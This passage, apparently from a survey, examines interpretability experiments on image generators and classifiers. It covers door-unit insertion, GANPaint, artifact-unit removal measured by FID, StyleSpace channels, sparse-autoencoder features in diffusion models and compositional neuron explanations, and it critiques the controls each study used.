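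Strengthening an existing door signal could also explain the doors that appeared on plain brick, though less easily. Layer4 might contain a door signal at those positions that is normally too weak to show in the image. Recording the door units' activations before each insertion would test this. Strengthening would account for much of the effect if the positions that respond are mostly ones where the units were already somewhat active, but not if positions where the units had been silent respond just as well. Leaving out positions next to an existing door or window would also make the count more informative.

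On current evidence, a context-dependent signal explains the most observations, and strengthening explains at least a few of the doors. Under either explanation, the label "door" names the right object but doesn't describe the conditions under which the units produce one. Network dissection was unlikely to reveal these conditions because it examines unaltered images, in which the door units are rarely active in the sky.

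### Painting with units

Bau and colleagues also built these interventions into a drawing program called GANPaint. Each button, such as "door" or "brick", controls a set of 20 units. Drawing forces these units on at the chosen positions, and erasing sets them to zero. In one example, a user paints a dome where a church had a steeple, and the generator renders the join between the dome and the building.

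The program first worked only on images that the generator had produced. Bau, Strobelt and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Photo Manipulation with a Generative Image Prior*, extended it to real photographs. Their method finds layer4 activations from which the generator can roughly reproduce the photograph, edits those activations, and adjusts the later layers so that the unedited parts match the original. At each painted position, the chosen units take the value

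$$\text{new activation} = s \times p$$

where p is the unit's average activation for the object and s is a strength set by the user. A strength of zero erases the object, and higher strengths draw it more forcefully. The same control could provide the stepwise test that the door experiment lacks.

GANPaint broadens the evidence because users can try objects, places and combinations that no experimenter selected. The church edits also worked on newly collected photographs from outside the training set. Users can easily find failed insertions too. Antonio Torralba, one of the researchers, told MIT News that the program might draw nothing when a user puts an object in an impossible place.

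Even a convincing demonstration does not show how often inserting the units works. A user who gets no door in one place will try another and is likely to remember the attempt that worked. People also tend to paint doors on walls, where the units are most effective. A proper measurement would have to record how often a brush stroke produces the named object and how much of the rest of the image changes, and test whether 20 other units work as well.

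In the photo-editing study, 206 people compared methods of blending the same generated object into a photograph, with 1,200 comparisons per method on 20 edited images. They preferred the new method to simple colour transfer 83.2% of the time, and to the best conventional blending method 52.8% of the time. Since both pictures in a comparison contained the same edit, the ratings do not measure whether the units produce what their labels name.

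Bau and colleagues also show a failed edit, in which erasing the chairs from a room left distorted shapes that look like chair legs. Chairs had similarly remained in the conference rooms after ablation.

### Rewriting the rules of a layer

Some of the same researchers later studied context by changing the weights of a single layer in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (Bau, Liu and colleagues, 2020). This alters every image the generator produces, whereas inserting door units alters the activations in one image. *A Survey on Leveraging Pre-trained Generative Adversarial Networks for Image Editing* (2022) presents this work as a follow-up to the failed door insertions. If doors can appear on walls but not in the sky, the generator has presumably learned a rule about where doors can appear, and changing that rule is a way to check.

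Bau and colleagues treat the weights W of a layer as a store of such rules. The activations at one position form a vector k, which describes the local context, and the layer responds with a small pattern of new activations, v ≈ Wk. Similar places in different images have similar vectors k. To make a chosen context k* produce a new pattern v*, they change the weights along a single direction:

$$W_{new} = W + \Lambda d^{T}, \qquad d = C^{-1}k^*$$

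C describes how the activations vary together across all contexts, and Λ is the adjustment needed to obtain v*. For any other context k, the output Wk changes by Λ times the dot product of d and k, so it barely changes when this product is near zero.

In the Progressive GAN that generates kitchens, forcing on window units adds windows to the wall and reflections to shiny tabletops elsewhere in the room. One experiment reversed this rule. The researchers generated 15 scenes with the window units both on and off, and a user marked the areas where the reflected light differed. They then looked for a change in one layer that would reverse the difference, and layer6 gave the best fit. In the altered generator, adding windows made the reflections dimmer.

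A small change in one layer after layer4 can reverse a relationship between distant objects. Layer6 did not necessarily store the original rule, because the new weights could override a rule that other layers compute.

Another experiment replaced domes with trees in images from StyleGANv2, a church generator of a different design, so that trees grew out of towers. Over 10,000 images, 48.65% of the dome pixels became tree pixels, while 92.03% changed as intended when domes were replaced with spires. The later layers of that generator can evidently draw at least some objects where they don't belong. The doors are therefore unlikely to be missing because of a general inability to draw odd combinations, though this result comes from another generator and from an edit that changed more than 20 units.

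The paper also reports that when the researchers kept the activations in one small patch and set all the others to zero, the generator usually drew the same object as in the full image. In Progressive GANs, they judged layer4 and later layers suitable for this. If the finding holds for doors, a door doesn't need a wall in the neighbouring positions to appear. But an ordinary door patch contains suitable values for all 512 units, whereas an insertion in the sky combines 20 door units with 492 that still have their sky values, so the conflict could be between units at the same position.

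*GAN Dissection* suggests the opposite, because its search skipped positions where no door would appear even with all 512 units at their door values. If those positions include the sky, the obstacle must be in the neighbouring positions. Copying all 512 activations from a real doorway into a patch of sky would help test this. If a door appeared, the sky values at that position had been the obstacle. Otherwise, the surrounding sky would be the more likely cause.

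## Removing units labelled as causing image defects

GANs sometimes generate images with visible defects, or artifacts, such as distorted objects or stains. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues looked for units that cause such defects in a Progressive GAN and switched them off. The segmenter has no category for defects, so people had to supply the label. If the label is right, removing these units should make the images look more realistic, rather than remove a type of object, as removing tree units should.

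### Twenty units flagged in ten minutes

For each of the 512 units in layer4, the researchers looked at the ten images that activated the unit most, out of a sample of 1,000. They flagged the unit if these images had noticeable defects. Finding 20 such units took about ten minutes.

This is a rough way to label a unit, because ten images do not show what it contributes to the other 990. The images that activate a unit most strongly can also be misleading, as with the "sofa" unit that was mostly active on ceilings. A flagged unit might also be active in defective images without causing the defects.

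To test the flagged units, Bau and colleagues set all 20 to zero and measured realism with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares a collection of generated images with a collection of real ones. A classifier trained on photographs first turns each image into a list of numbers describing its content. FID then compares the means μ and covariances Σ of these numbers in the real (r) and generated (g) collections:

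$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

If each image is described by a single number, the FID is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. For example, if the real images have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and the generated ones have a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 1, the FID is 3² + 1² = 10. A lower FID is better. Because the FID compares collections of images, a set of flawless images can still score badly if its mix of scenes differs from that of the real images.

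Bau and colleagues also asked people whether each altered image looked more realistic than its original, and collected 20,000 answers.

| Units removed | FID | Altered image preferred |
|---|---|---|
| none | 43.16 | – |
| 20 flagged by people | 27.14 | 72.4% |
| 20 random | 43.17 | 49.9% |
| 20 with the worst FID of their own | 27.6 | not given |
| all 30 units in either chosen set | 26.1 | not given |

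The random control shows that removing 20 random units does not help. It is a fairly weak control, though, because the researchers computed FID on 10,000 images in which the flagged units were highly active. Random units are not unusually active in those images, so removing them takes away less activity. A stricter control would remove 20 unflagged units that are as active in those images as the flagged ones.

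The 16-point drop was measured on these selected images, in which the flagged units are most active, so the gain across the generator's ordinary output is probably much smaller. Bau and colleagues say that the repaired network beats state-of-the-art GANs, but a fair comparison would need unselected images.

FID could even fall when removing units repairs no defect. For example, the 10,000 church images in which the tree units were most active would contain more trees than real photographs do. This would raise the FID, and removing the tree units would lower it again. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that choosing images by a unit's activation skews the collection, but they found that the images chosen for most units still have a good FID, so skew alone rarely produces a very bad one.

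The human ratings avoid this problem because people compared each altered image with its original. They are therefore the better evidence that the flagged units contribute to defects, even though more than a quarter of the answers did not favour the altered image.

### Two sets that share half their units

Bau and colleagues also tried to replace the human annotators with an automatic score. For each unit, they generated 200,000 images, kept the 10,000 that activated it most, and computed the FID of those images against 50,000 real ones. Of the 20 units with the worst scores, 10 were also among the 20 that people had flagged. Two random sets of 20 would share fewer than one unit on average.

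Removing the automatically chosen units gave almost the same FID as removing the flagged ones. One explanation is that removing the ten shared units produces nearly all of the improvement. If the units' effects were additive, the three FID results would imply that the shared units account for about 14.5 of the 17.1 points of improvement from removing all 30. The ten units that only people flagged would contribute 1.5 points, and the ten that only the automatic method chose would contribute 1.0.

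The effects of removing units may not be additive. Several units may produce a defect jointly, so that removing any large part of the group is enough to prevent it. Removing either set may also leave FID little room to improve, since even defect-free images from this generator would not have an FID of zero. Removing only the ten shared units would help to separate these possibilities. If FID fell to about 28 or 29, removing the other flagged units as well would improve it little.

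Either way, up to half of the flagged units might have almost no effect on the defects.

### Using a classifier to locate the defects

*Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks* (Tousi, Jeong and colleagues, 2021) found that bad FID is an unreliable label for units that cause defects. In a generator of church images, unit 134 in layer6 had the fifth-worst FID of 512 units, but the images that activated it most looked natural. The researchers therefore looked for units that are active where the defect appears.

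They labelled 2,000 generated images by hand as normal or defective and trained a classifier to distinguish normal, defective and real images. They then applied Grad-CAM, a method that marks the regions of an image that most influenced a classifier's decision. They used the marked regions as rough outlines of the defects and took each unit's average IoU with them as its "defective score". This is network dissection with the classifier in place of the segmenter. The outlines may be wrong where the classifier has learned to associate defects with harmless features.

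Removing the 20 highest-scoring units in layer6 repaired some images but left others with a hole in a church wall or an unnatural texture. Each kind of defect involved several units, and the top 20 did not include all the units for the texture error. That error disappeared when the researchers removed 15 texture units they had picked by hand. Removing more and more units did not solve the problem, because it degraded the trees and the church along with the stain.

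Their final method weakens units in several successive layers instead of switching them off in one. In each layer up to layer6, it takes the 20% of units with the highest defective scores and applies

$$\text{new activation} = 0.9 \times (1 - \text{score}) \times \text{old activation}$$

with the scores rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A unit with a score of 0.5 keeps 45% of its activation, and one with a score of 1 keeps none. In a layer of 512 units, this changes about 100, far more than the 20 in the original experiment.

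Tousi and colleagues compared the methods on 1,000 defective images from each of three Progressive GANs. The table gives the FID.

| Intervention | Churches | Faces | Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 46.95 | 36.16 | 61.17 |
| random units | 53.43 | 42.10 | 67.46 |
| units with the worst FID | 40.66 | 44.37 | 48.48 |
| units with the highest defective scores | 32.82 | 35.40 | 44.93 |
| weakening across layers | 23.96 | 34.71 | 40.71 |
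| normal images, for comparison | 22.37 | 29.80 | 29.15 |

For churches and bedrooms, the results support Bau and colleagues, since both ways of choosing units in a single layer improved the images and removing random units did not. For faces, removing the units with the worst FID did more harm than removing random ones, so this automatic selection does not work in every generator.

Random removal made the images worse here but made no difference in the original experiment. The difference may be due to the number of units removed. Tousi and colleagues give 20% as their setting throughout the comparison, so the random control may have removed about 100 units instead of 20.

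People then relabelled 500 repaired images from each generator. They judged 54.5% of the churches, 53% of the faces and 46.8% of the bedrooms to be normal, and saw some improvement in at least 86% of each group. Measured by FID, weakening units across layers closed 94% of the gap between defective and normal churches but only 23% of the gap for faces, although people judged similar shares of the two groups to be normal. The paper reports no relabelling of unaltered images as a control, and some borderline images would probably pass as normal on a second viewing even without repair.

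### Finding the units without labelled images

Jeong, Han and Choi (2021), three members of the same group, then worked without human labels in *An Unsupervised Way to Understand Artifact Generating Internal Units*. They started from the observation that activations in defective regions often depend on a very specific random vector z. A small change to z switches these activations off, while the activation behind a well-drawn mouth persists through much larger changes.

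To measure this, they change one entry of z at a time and find how far it can move in each direction before the activation reaches zero. They fit a parabola through the two end points and the starting point, and average its curvature over all entries of z. They suspect units with sharper average curvature of causing defects. In an invented example, if an activation of 6 falls to zero after a move of 2 in either direction, the parabola's squared term has a coefficient of −1.5. If it took a move of 20, the coefficient would be −0.015, a much flatter curve.

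Images with many steeply curved activations tended to look worse. Jeong and colleagues scored them with the Realism Score, which rates a single image by how close it is to real ones. In six of seven generators, out of 10,000 images, the 1,000 with the most curvature scored lower than the 1,000 with the least. The exception was the one that generated horse images.

Their causal test was less successful. They weakened the 100 most steeply curved units per layer in the early layers, using the method of Tousi and colleagues. The Realism Score of the high-curvature images rose in five generators but fell in the other two, from 1.017 to 1.002 for Progressive GAN bedrooms and from 1.012 to 1.000 for churches. Tousi and colleagues had succeeded on both kinds of scene with units chosen by defective score. Jeong and colleagues suggest that severe defects need a more sophisticated method than simple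 ablation. Alternatively, curvature may be better for identifying defective images than for choosing which units to remove. Jeong and colleagues report no control with randomly chosen units for the repair, so the five gains are also hard to attribute to the choice of units.

They also offer a partial explanation of where such units come from. If a unit's activity helps the discriminator recognise an image as fake, training reduces that activity and shrinks the range of z over which the unit is active. Defects would then come from small ranges that training has not finished removing. They describe the theoretical reason for the link as an open question.

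### Defective or merely unusual?

Removing these units may improve images partly by making them more ordinary. Tousi and colleagues found that their repair sometimes removed a person's glasses instead of completing the defective background. In Jeong and colleagues' experiment on StyleGAN2, a later GAN design, repaired faces had a Realism Score of 1.097, compared with 1.075 for randomly chosen faces. Undoing defects would be unlikely to make faces more realistic than average unless the repair also removed unusual features.

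Choi, Chang and Choi (2022), in *Can We Find Neurons that Cause Unrealistic Images in Deep Generative Networks?*, tested the role of rarity directly. They counted how often each neuron, meaning a single position in a unit's map, was active across 30,000 random vectors. In three early layers of a StyleGAN2 face generator, they switched off every neuron that was active at most 30% of the time. On 1,300 images that people had labelled defective, FID fell from 48.9 to 29.6. This was the best result from 24 combinations of layers and cut-offs tried on the same images, so it probably overstates the gain somewhat.

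Switching off a random 30% of the active neurons in the same three layers raised FID to 178.0. The contrast with removing rare neurons is large, but the random set may have contained many more neurons, including common ones that the face depends on. In the earliest layer alone, random removal gave an FID of 43.5, slightly better than the 44.9 from removing rare neurons. Removing random neurons can also improve FID on defective images, so a fall in FID is weak evidence about particular units without a random control for comparison.

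The rare neurons also contribute to variety. Choi and colleagues compared the 2,000 faces with the most active rare neurons to the 2,000 with the fewest. Precision, which measures how many generated images resemble real ones, was lower in the group with many active rare neurons, at 0.76 against 0.91. Recall, which measures how much of the variety of real images the generated ones cover, was higher, at 0.48 against 0.22. They conclude that defects may be failed attempts at diversity. "Rare feature" would then be a more accurate label for these neurons than "defect", since they also help produce unusual images that succeed.

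*Feature Proliferation* (Song, Liang and colleagues, 2023) is the only one of these studies that tested the label by both removing and inserting the suspect features. In StyleGAN2, setting one unit's map in an early layer to zero removed a defect from a face, and inserting the defective features into a well-formed image produced a similar defect. The paper shows only one example of each and does not compare the results with those for other maps.

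Song and colleagues flag a map only in images where its mean is more than two standard deviations from its usual value, so they do not treat any unit as permanently defective. Such extreme values can dominate the next layer's sums and spread from there. They trace this to a step in StyleGAN2 that assumes each layer's inputs have a standard deviation of 1 instead of measuring it. They did not see significant spreading in the original StyleGAN, which rescales each map by its measured values. The explanation therefore may not apply to the Progressive GAN units, but it shows how a unit could cause defects in some images and be useful in others.

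Recent methods for diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise, also detect abnormal behaviour instead of relying on a fixed set of units. *Temporal Score Analysis for Understanding and Correcting Diffusion Artifacts* (2025) links defects to image regions that change abnormally during generation. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Backbone Refinement for Diffusion Models via Internal-Latent Analysis*, compare the activations in a deep layer with their running average and suppress those that deviate most during the first 40% of the steps. They report fewer defects without retraining. The suppressed activations can differ between images and steps, so the method does not need any unit to have a permanent "defect" label.

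## Single channels in StyleGAN and learned features in diffusion models

Removing 20 units from a Progressive GAN to erase trees from its church images still left nearly half of the tree area. *StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2020) showed that changing a single unit in the later StyleGAN2 can be enough to turn a person's hair gray. Diffusion models have since overtaken GANs at producing images from text, and researchers have begun to test learned combinations of units in these models instead of single units.

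### One style value per channel

StyleGAN2 converts the random vector z into a second vector, w, of 512 numbers. Each layer uses w to compute a style value for each of its input channels. The layer multiplies the weights applied to channel u by the style value s_u, which has the same effect as multiplying the channel's whole activation map by s_u, and then rescales its output. A generator of 1024 × 1024 face images has 6,048 style values for activation maps and another 3,040 for side layers that turn the maps into colours.

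To edit an image, Wu and colleagues change only one style value. Setting it to zero comes close to ablating the channel. Raising it strengthens the pattern already there across the whole map, unlike inserting a door unit, so this method can't be used to test whether a door appears in a chosen patch of sky.

### Matching a channel to a region or an attribute

Network dissection compares a segmented region with the places where a unit is active. Wu and colleagues compare it with the places where the image changes when the style value changes slightly. They compute this gradient map on a grid of 32 × 32 cells and keep as many of the strongest cells as the region contains. With G for those cells and M for the region, the overlap score is

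$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{number of cells in both } G \text{ and } M}{(\text{number of cells in } M)^2}$$

Dividing by the square of a region's size biases the score toward small regions. Suppose a channel's gradient covers 150 of the 200 cells showing hair and 10 of the 20 showing a mouth. The score is 150 / 40,000, or about 0.004, for hair and 10 / 400, or 0.025, for the mouth. The mouth scores higher even though the gradient covers a smaller share of it.

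Wu and colleagues repeat this for 1,000 images. They call a channel locally active if the same region ranks first in most of the images and no other region ranks first more than half as often.

| Generator | Channels tested | Locally active | Regions they affect most often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 6,048 | 1,871 (30.9%) | clothes, hair |
| Cars | 5,952 | 913 (15.3%) | windows, wheels |
| Bedrooms | 5,376 | 421 (7.8%) | bed |

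A channel with no effect on the image could not get a label this way, so the inert unit of the toy network would go unlabelled. The overlap shows where the image changes but not what changes there. To find out, the researchers looked at edited images for the ten most localised channels in each region of the face. They judged all ten meaningful for eyebrows but only four for ears and four for the neck. The ear channels separately control whether the ear is visible, its shape and whether it has an earring.

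A second method starts from an attribute, such as gray hair, and a set of example images that show it. For each channel, Wu and colleagues measure how far its style value lies from the generator's average, in standard deviations, and calculate

$$\text{relevance} = \frac{|\text{mean deviation over the examples}|}{\text{spread of the deviations over the examples}}$$

A channel that is 2 standard deviations above average on gray-haired faces, with a spread of 0.5 from face to face, scores 4. If the spread were 2, it would score only 1.

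This relevance score is a correlation, like the IoU of a tree unit, so testing whether a channel controls an attribute requires changing the channel. Wu and colleagues used classifiers to collect 1,000 examples of each of 26 facial attributes, then inspected the effects of the 30 highest-ranked channels by eye. For 16 attributes, they found at least one channel that controlled the attribute without obvious side effects. The top-ranked channel did so for 14 of those 16. Ranking by examples therefore predicted the effect well where a suitable channel existed.

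Some of the 16 labels need qualification. The hat channel changes the hat's size, the earring channel is partly tied to gender, and one channel controls both black and blond hair. The search found no single channel for "young", though it found separate ones for wrinkles, glasses and gray hair. It also missed channels for arched and bushy eyebrows that the gradient method had found, so failing to find a channel doesn't prove that none exists.

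### How specific is the edit?

Wu and colleagues introduced Attribute Dependency to measure how much editing one attribute changes others. They edit an image until a classifier's score for the target attribute has changed by a fixed number of standard deviations. They then run classifiers for the other attributes, divide each change in score by that score's usual standard deviation, and average the results. If graying the hair changed three other scores by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations, the Attribute Dependency would be 0.2. A second version takes the largest change, here 0.3.

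On 3,000 images per attribute, editing single channels for gender, gray hair and lipstick gave lower Attribute Dependency than two earlier methods, GANSpace and InterFaceGAN, at every strength tested. The methods were compared at equal changes in the target attribute, so none could look more specific just by changing the target less. The researchers also measured how much the scores varied when they changed only the generator's random noise inputs, which barely affect the picture.

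The classifiers have their own biases. Wu and colleagues found that the lipstick classifier could miss obvious lipstick on a man, because it had learned to associate lipstick with women. They therefore relied on changes in the scores and ignored which side of the decision threshold an image fell on. That reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because if a classifier confuses two attributes, its scores can show a side effect where there is none. The comparison also covers only three attributes for which all three methods had found an edit, so it leaves out the ten without a suitable channel.

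### Why one channel was enough

The contrast with the 20 tree units is smaller than it looks, because graying the hair changes a property of something that stays in the picture, whereas the church experiment tried to remove whole trees. About 116 channels in the bedroom generator are locally active on the bed. Wu and colleagues do not report removing a bed with any one of them, and removing it might well take many.

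The architecture could still matter. Wu and colleagues trained statistical models to predict 31 facial attributes from either the numbers in w or the style values. They then scored how far each attribute depended on a single number, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 0.57 for w and 0.87 for the style values. They say w scored lower because each of its numbers affects the style values of whole layers. This shows that channels are a better place to intervene than w within StyleGAN2, but the comparison didn't include a Progressive GAN, so we can't conclude from it that StyleGAN2's channels are more specific than a Progressive GAN's.

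There is also evidence against a purely architectural explanation. In *Network Bending*, Broad, Leymarie and Grierson (2021) also used StyleGAN2 and report that manipulating individual features does not normally produce a meaningful result, which they attribute to redundancy. Both claims can be true if most channels have little interesting effect and a good search finds the exceptions. More than two thirds of the channels in the face generator, and over nine tenths in the bedroom generator, failed the test for local activity.

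The selection method and the easier target therefore probably explain much of the difference. Running the gradient method on the Progressive GAN for churches would test this directly. If it found single units that changed the colour of a roof or the size of a door, the architecture would explain less of the difference.

### Swapping channels between two images

Scaling a channel and forcing it to a constant share a weakness, since both can give the later layers activations that never occur in ordinary images. Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*, took the new values from another generated image instead. If r₁ and r₂ are the activations behind two images and U is a group of channels, then

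hybrid image = f(r₂ at U, r₁ everywhere else)

where f is the rest of the generator. The channels in U receive values that have already occurred together, in a spatial pattern that the generator itself produced. By contrast, giving 20 door units their separate averages can create a combination that no real door has.

Besserve and colleagues call an intervention faithful if the unaltered generator could have produced the resulting image. Swapping doesn't guarantee this, because the swapped group may still conflict with the remaining channels. They prove that a swap is faithful if the group and the remaining channels depend on separate parts of the random vector, but in an ordinary generator both usually depend on all of it. Copying door channels into a patch of sky could therefore fail for the same reasons as inserting constants.

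To choose the groups, the researchers swapped one channel at a time between many random pairs of images, averaged the absolute change at each pixel to make an influence map, and grouped channels with similar maps. An influence map resembles an average causal effect, except that it measures any change in the image instead of the change in the amount of one concept. The method used no segmenter or list of concepts, so people named the groups only after seeing what each one changed.

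In a variational autoencoder, another kind of image generator, three groups of channels corresponded to the background, the face and the hair. Clusterings of overlapping parts of the data agreed by more than 90% when there were three groups, and by much less when there were four. The groups in a simple GAN trained on the same celebrity photographs were less clear. One combined the eyes and mouth with the top of the head, and another combined hair with background. Grouping channels by what they affect therefore doesn't guarantee that the groups match human concepts.

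Besserve and colleagues also tested BEGAN, a GAN that makes sharper faces. Swapping one group transferred the hair, while the other two changed different features of the face. The FID between the hybrids and real photographs was 2% to 16% higher than for ordinary generated images, so the swaps reduced overall quality only slightly. But FID would not reveal a swap that changed the wrong feature if the face still looked realistic.

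BEGAN's images changed noticeably only when the same group was swapped in two successive layers. Something similar held for BigGAN, which generates many kinds of object. Its hybrid images could keep a bird and change the background, or put a teddy bear in a tree. These results make it more plausible that later layers restored the tables and chairs in the conference rooms. The evidence is indirect because both networks have extra connections that carry information around a layer, so changing one layer leaves that information intact.

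Network Bending also uses groups, but to give artists more control. For each StyleGAN2 layer, Broad and colleagues train a small network to summarise every activation map in ten numbers. They average these numbers over 1,000 images and use the results to cluster the channels. A user can switch off a cluster, multiply its activations, or rotate and enlarge its maps before they reach the next layer. The clusters are based on where channels are active, so their effects still need testing, and striking pictures don't measure how specific those effects are. *AttentionBender* (2026) applies the same idea to video diffusion models by transforming the maps that relate words in the prompt to places in the picture.

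### Learned features in a text-to-image model

In all these experiments, the labeled units are the network's own channels, alone or in groups. Units can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to approximate a layer's activations at each position as a weighted sum of a few patterns from a large learned dictionary. Each pattern is called a feature, and its weight, which is zero at most positions, serves as its activation.

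A feature can involve many units, so this approach may separate concepts that share units. Surkov, Wendler and colleagues applied it in *One-Step is Enough* (2024) to SDXL Turbo, a diffusion model that needs only one to four steps to turn noise into an image matching a text prompt. They used 1.5 million prompts to train sparse autoencoders on four of the 11 blocks where the prompt enters the network. The main version has 5,120 features per block, of which 160 can be active at any one position.

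Switching a feature on or off means adding or subtracting its pattern at chosen positions:

$$h'_{ij} = h_{ij} + A_{ij}\, f$$

Here h is the block's original output at position (i, j), f is the feature's pattern and A is the strength. A positive A switches the feature on and a negative A suppresses it.

Surkov and colleagues tested whether features carry specific visual content by moving them between images. In one case, they generated "a cute little pig with big eyes" and the same picture with a bunny, starting from identical noise. They outlined both animals with a segmenter and ranked features by how much larger their share of the activation was inside the pig than inside the bunny. They then generated the bunny again while adding the top pig features and subtracting the top bunny features.

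They did this for 296 pairs of prompts in nine categories, such as changing an object, its colour or the background. Two other networks measured how much the edited image differed from the original and how well it matched the new prompt. A good edit should greatly improve the match while changing the image only slightly.

Learned features did better than single neurons in eight of the nine categories. This comparison matters most for unit labels because both methods ranked their candidates in a similar way. Learned features also did better than transferring the whole difference in activations, although that cruder edit was highly effective too. The researchers had checked by hand that every pair of images showed the relevant content and that the outlines were right, so the results describe favourable cases.

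The exception was deleting objects, where the object often moved to another part of the image instead. One likely reason is that the prompt still includes the object, and the edit changes only the positions where it originally appeared. As with the chairs in the conference rooms, the features help draw an object but don't determine whether the image contains it.

Some features matched a concept well but failed the causal test. Surkov and colleagues used an earlier set of autoencoders to examine the nine most active features in each block for a prompt about a sloth in a tuxedo at a barbecue. In a block that adds local detail, the features for collars, suit buttons and party decorations had the expected effects, but three of the nine did not. One of the three was active on pavilions across many images, yet changing it did not have the effect expected from its label. In another block, most features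 had clear patterns of activity, but changing them altered the images only subtly. Features in the detail block also seemed to need suitable features in other blocks to influence the image, much as door units need a wall.

A feature can also appear to have no effect because of how it was inserted. The standard SDXL model runs its network twice at each step, with and without the prompt, and amplifies the difference. When the researchers added a tiger-texture feature to both runs, the two additions counteracted each other, and no texture appeared even at twice the usual strength. Adding the feature only to the run with the prompt produced the texture.

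### Removing styles and objects

Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, used learned features to stop Stable Diffusion, another text-to-image model, from producing particular concepts. They worked with a version of the model trained on 50 artistic styles and 20 kinds of object. They labelled features by comparing images generated from prompts with and without the concept:

score = (feature's share of all activation with the concept) − (its share without the concept)

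The features with the highest scores get the concept's name. For a style, the method selected a single feature at each step of generation, and for an object an average of 1.9, out of 20,480. Where such a feature is more active than its average, the method changes its activation to

$$\text{new activation} = \gamma \times \mu \times \text{old activation}$$

where μ is the feature's mean activation on images of the concept and γ is a negative number. This goes well beyond ablation. The researchers used γ = −1 for every style but tuned it separately for each object, down to −30 for cats, frogs and fish. With γ = −30 and μ = 0.5, an activation of 0.8 becomes −12. If the cat then disappears, the feature clearly has influence over cats, but the model may not have needed it to draw them. Setting the feature to zero would be the better test of that.

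Cywiński and Deja used classifiers to count what disappeared and what remained. The table includes their results and those they cite for SalUn, a method that retrains selected weights.

| Method and target | Target not recognised | Other targets of the same kind recognised | Other kind recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron, styles | 96.76% | 98.70% | 98.10% |
| SAeUron, objects | 84.23% | 90.05% | 76.78% |
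| SalUn, objects | 86.91% | 96.35% | 99.59% |

The last column shows how often the classifier recognised objects after a style was removed, and styles after an object was removed. Removing a style barely affected object recognition, but removing an object left the classifier unable to recognise the style in almost a quarter of the images. Most of these failures can't come from the original model, because SalUn preserved the styles almost perfectly.

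The first column counts every image in which the classifier doesn't recognise the target, even if the image contains a badly distorted cat. The classifier also often labelled removed objects as present when the researchers tried to bring them back with specially constructed prompts, although the objects were still absent. It must assign an object label even to an image with no object, so its labels became largely random.

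As well as removing style features, Cywiński and Deja strengthened them while generating images from an empty prompt, and the images took on the corresponding styles. These are only examples, but together with the removals they are good evidence for the style labels.

The object labels may be too broad. When the researchers showed a language model where the rabbit features were active, it described them as responding to faces and ears, and it described the tree features in terms of branches and foliage. Removing the part of a rabbit that makes it recognisable could be enough to stop the classifier from detecting it, so successful removal does not show whether "rabbit" or "rabbit's face" is the better label.

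Labels also depend on the sparse autoencoder's training data. Cywiński and Deja trained one on only half of the styles and then tried to remove each style. The target style became unrecognisable in 99.76% of images when it was in the training half, but in only 51.00% when it was not. Recognition of other styles also fell, from 99.23% to 67.38%. A sparse autoencoder can therefore lack a specific feature for a concept that the image model can draw.

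*SAEmnesia* (2025) raises another objection, that training without labels can spread one concept over several features. This may be the case even when changing one or two features is enough to suppress the concept, since a strong negative multiplier may compensate for the features left alone. *SAEmnesia* therefore uses labels during training. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) also builds concept identity into the training, so that different concepts activate different patterns of features. This may make removal more precise, but a successful label then partly reflects a structure imposed by the researchers, and only an intervention can show whether the image model relies on that structure.

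## Labels written in words and learned features in later classifiers

The experiments on scene classifiers tested single-name labels from a fixed list, such as "bed" or "snow". Since 2020, researchers have also labelled units with logical formulas and with phrases in ordinary English, and more recently they have used learned features in place of units. A more detailed label implies a narrower prediction about what an intervention should change, so an experiment has more chances to prove the label wrong.

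### Formulas in place of single concepts

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, extended network dissection to concepts joined by "and", "or" and "not". They examined the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. For each unit, they first found which of 1,105 single concepts best matched its thresholded map. They then tried adding every concept to each of the ten best formulas and kept the ten results with the highest IoU, repeating this to build formulas of up to ten concepts.

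Network dissection gives unit 106 the label "bullring", with an IoU of only 0.05. A ten-concept formula raises the IoU to 0.17. The formula includes volleyball courts, baseball fields and tennis courts but excludes football fields. The unit evidently responds to sports grounds in general, and "bullring" was the closest single label.

Across the layer, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten. Some of this gain is automatic, because a search that can keep adding terms will find some that fit the images by chance. Scoring the finished formulas on new images would show how much of the gain remains. Mu and Andreas also inspected 128 random units and judged that 69% responded to a meaningful combination of concepts and 31% to at least some unrelated things.

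A formula can change the prediction that an ablation should test. Unit 483, for example, has the formula "(water or river) and not blue". Removing a unit that detects all water should harm the recognition of any scene with water. If the formula is right, removing unit 483 should instead harm the recognition of photographs with green or brown water, even within a single class.

Suppose that 80 of 100 swimming-hole photographs show green or brown water and 20 show blue water, and that removing the unit makes the network misclassify 20 more of them. Class accuracy drops by 20 points whichever photographs are affected. Under the label "water", about 16 of the new errors should be on photographs of green or brown water and 4 on those of blue water, whereas under the formula nearly all 20 should be on photographs of green or brown water. The experimenter therefore has to split the class by water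 colour to test the formula.

Mu and Andreas matched formulas only to the top 0.5% of a unit's activations, so ablating the unit also removes weaker activations that the formula doesn't describe. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, raise this limitation and search for formulas over several ranges of activation. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) adds that the usual search can miss the best formula because it keeps only a few candidates at each step.

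### Editing the photograph instead of the unit

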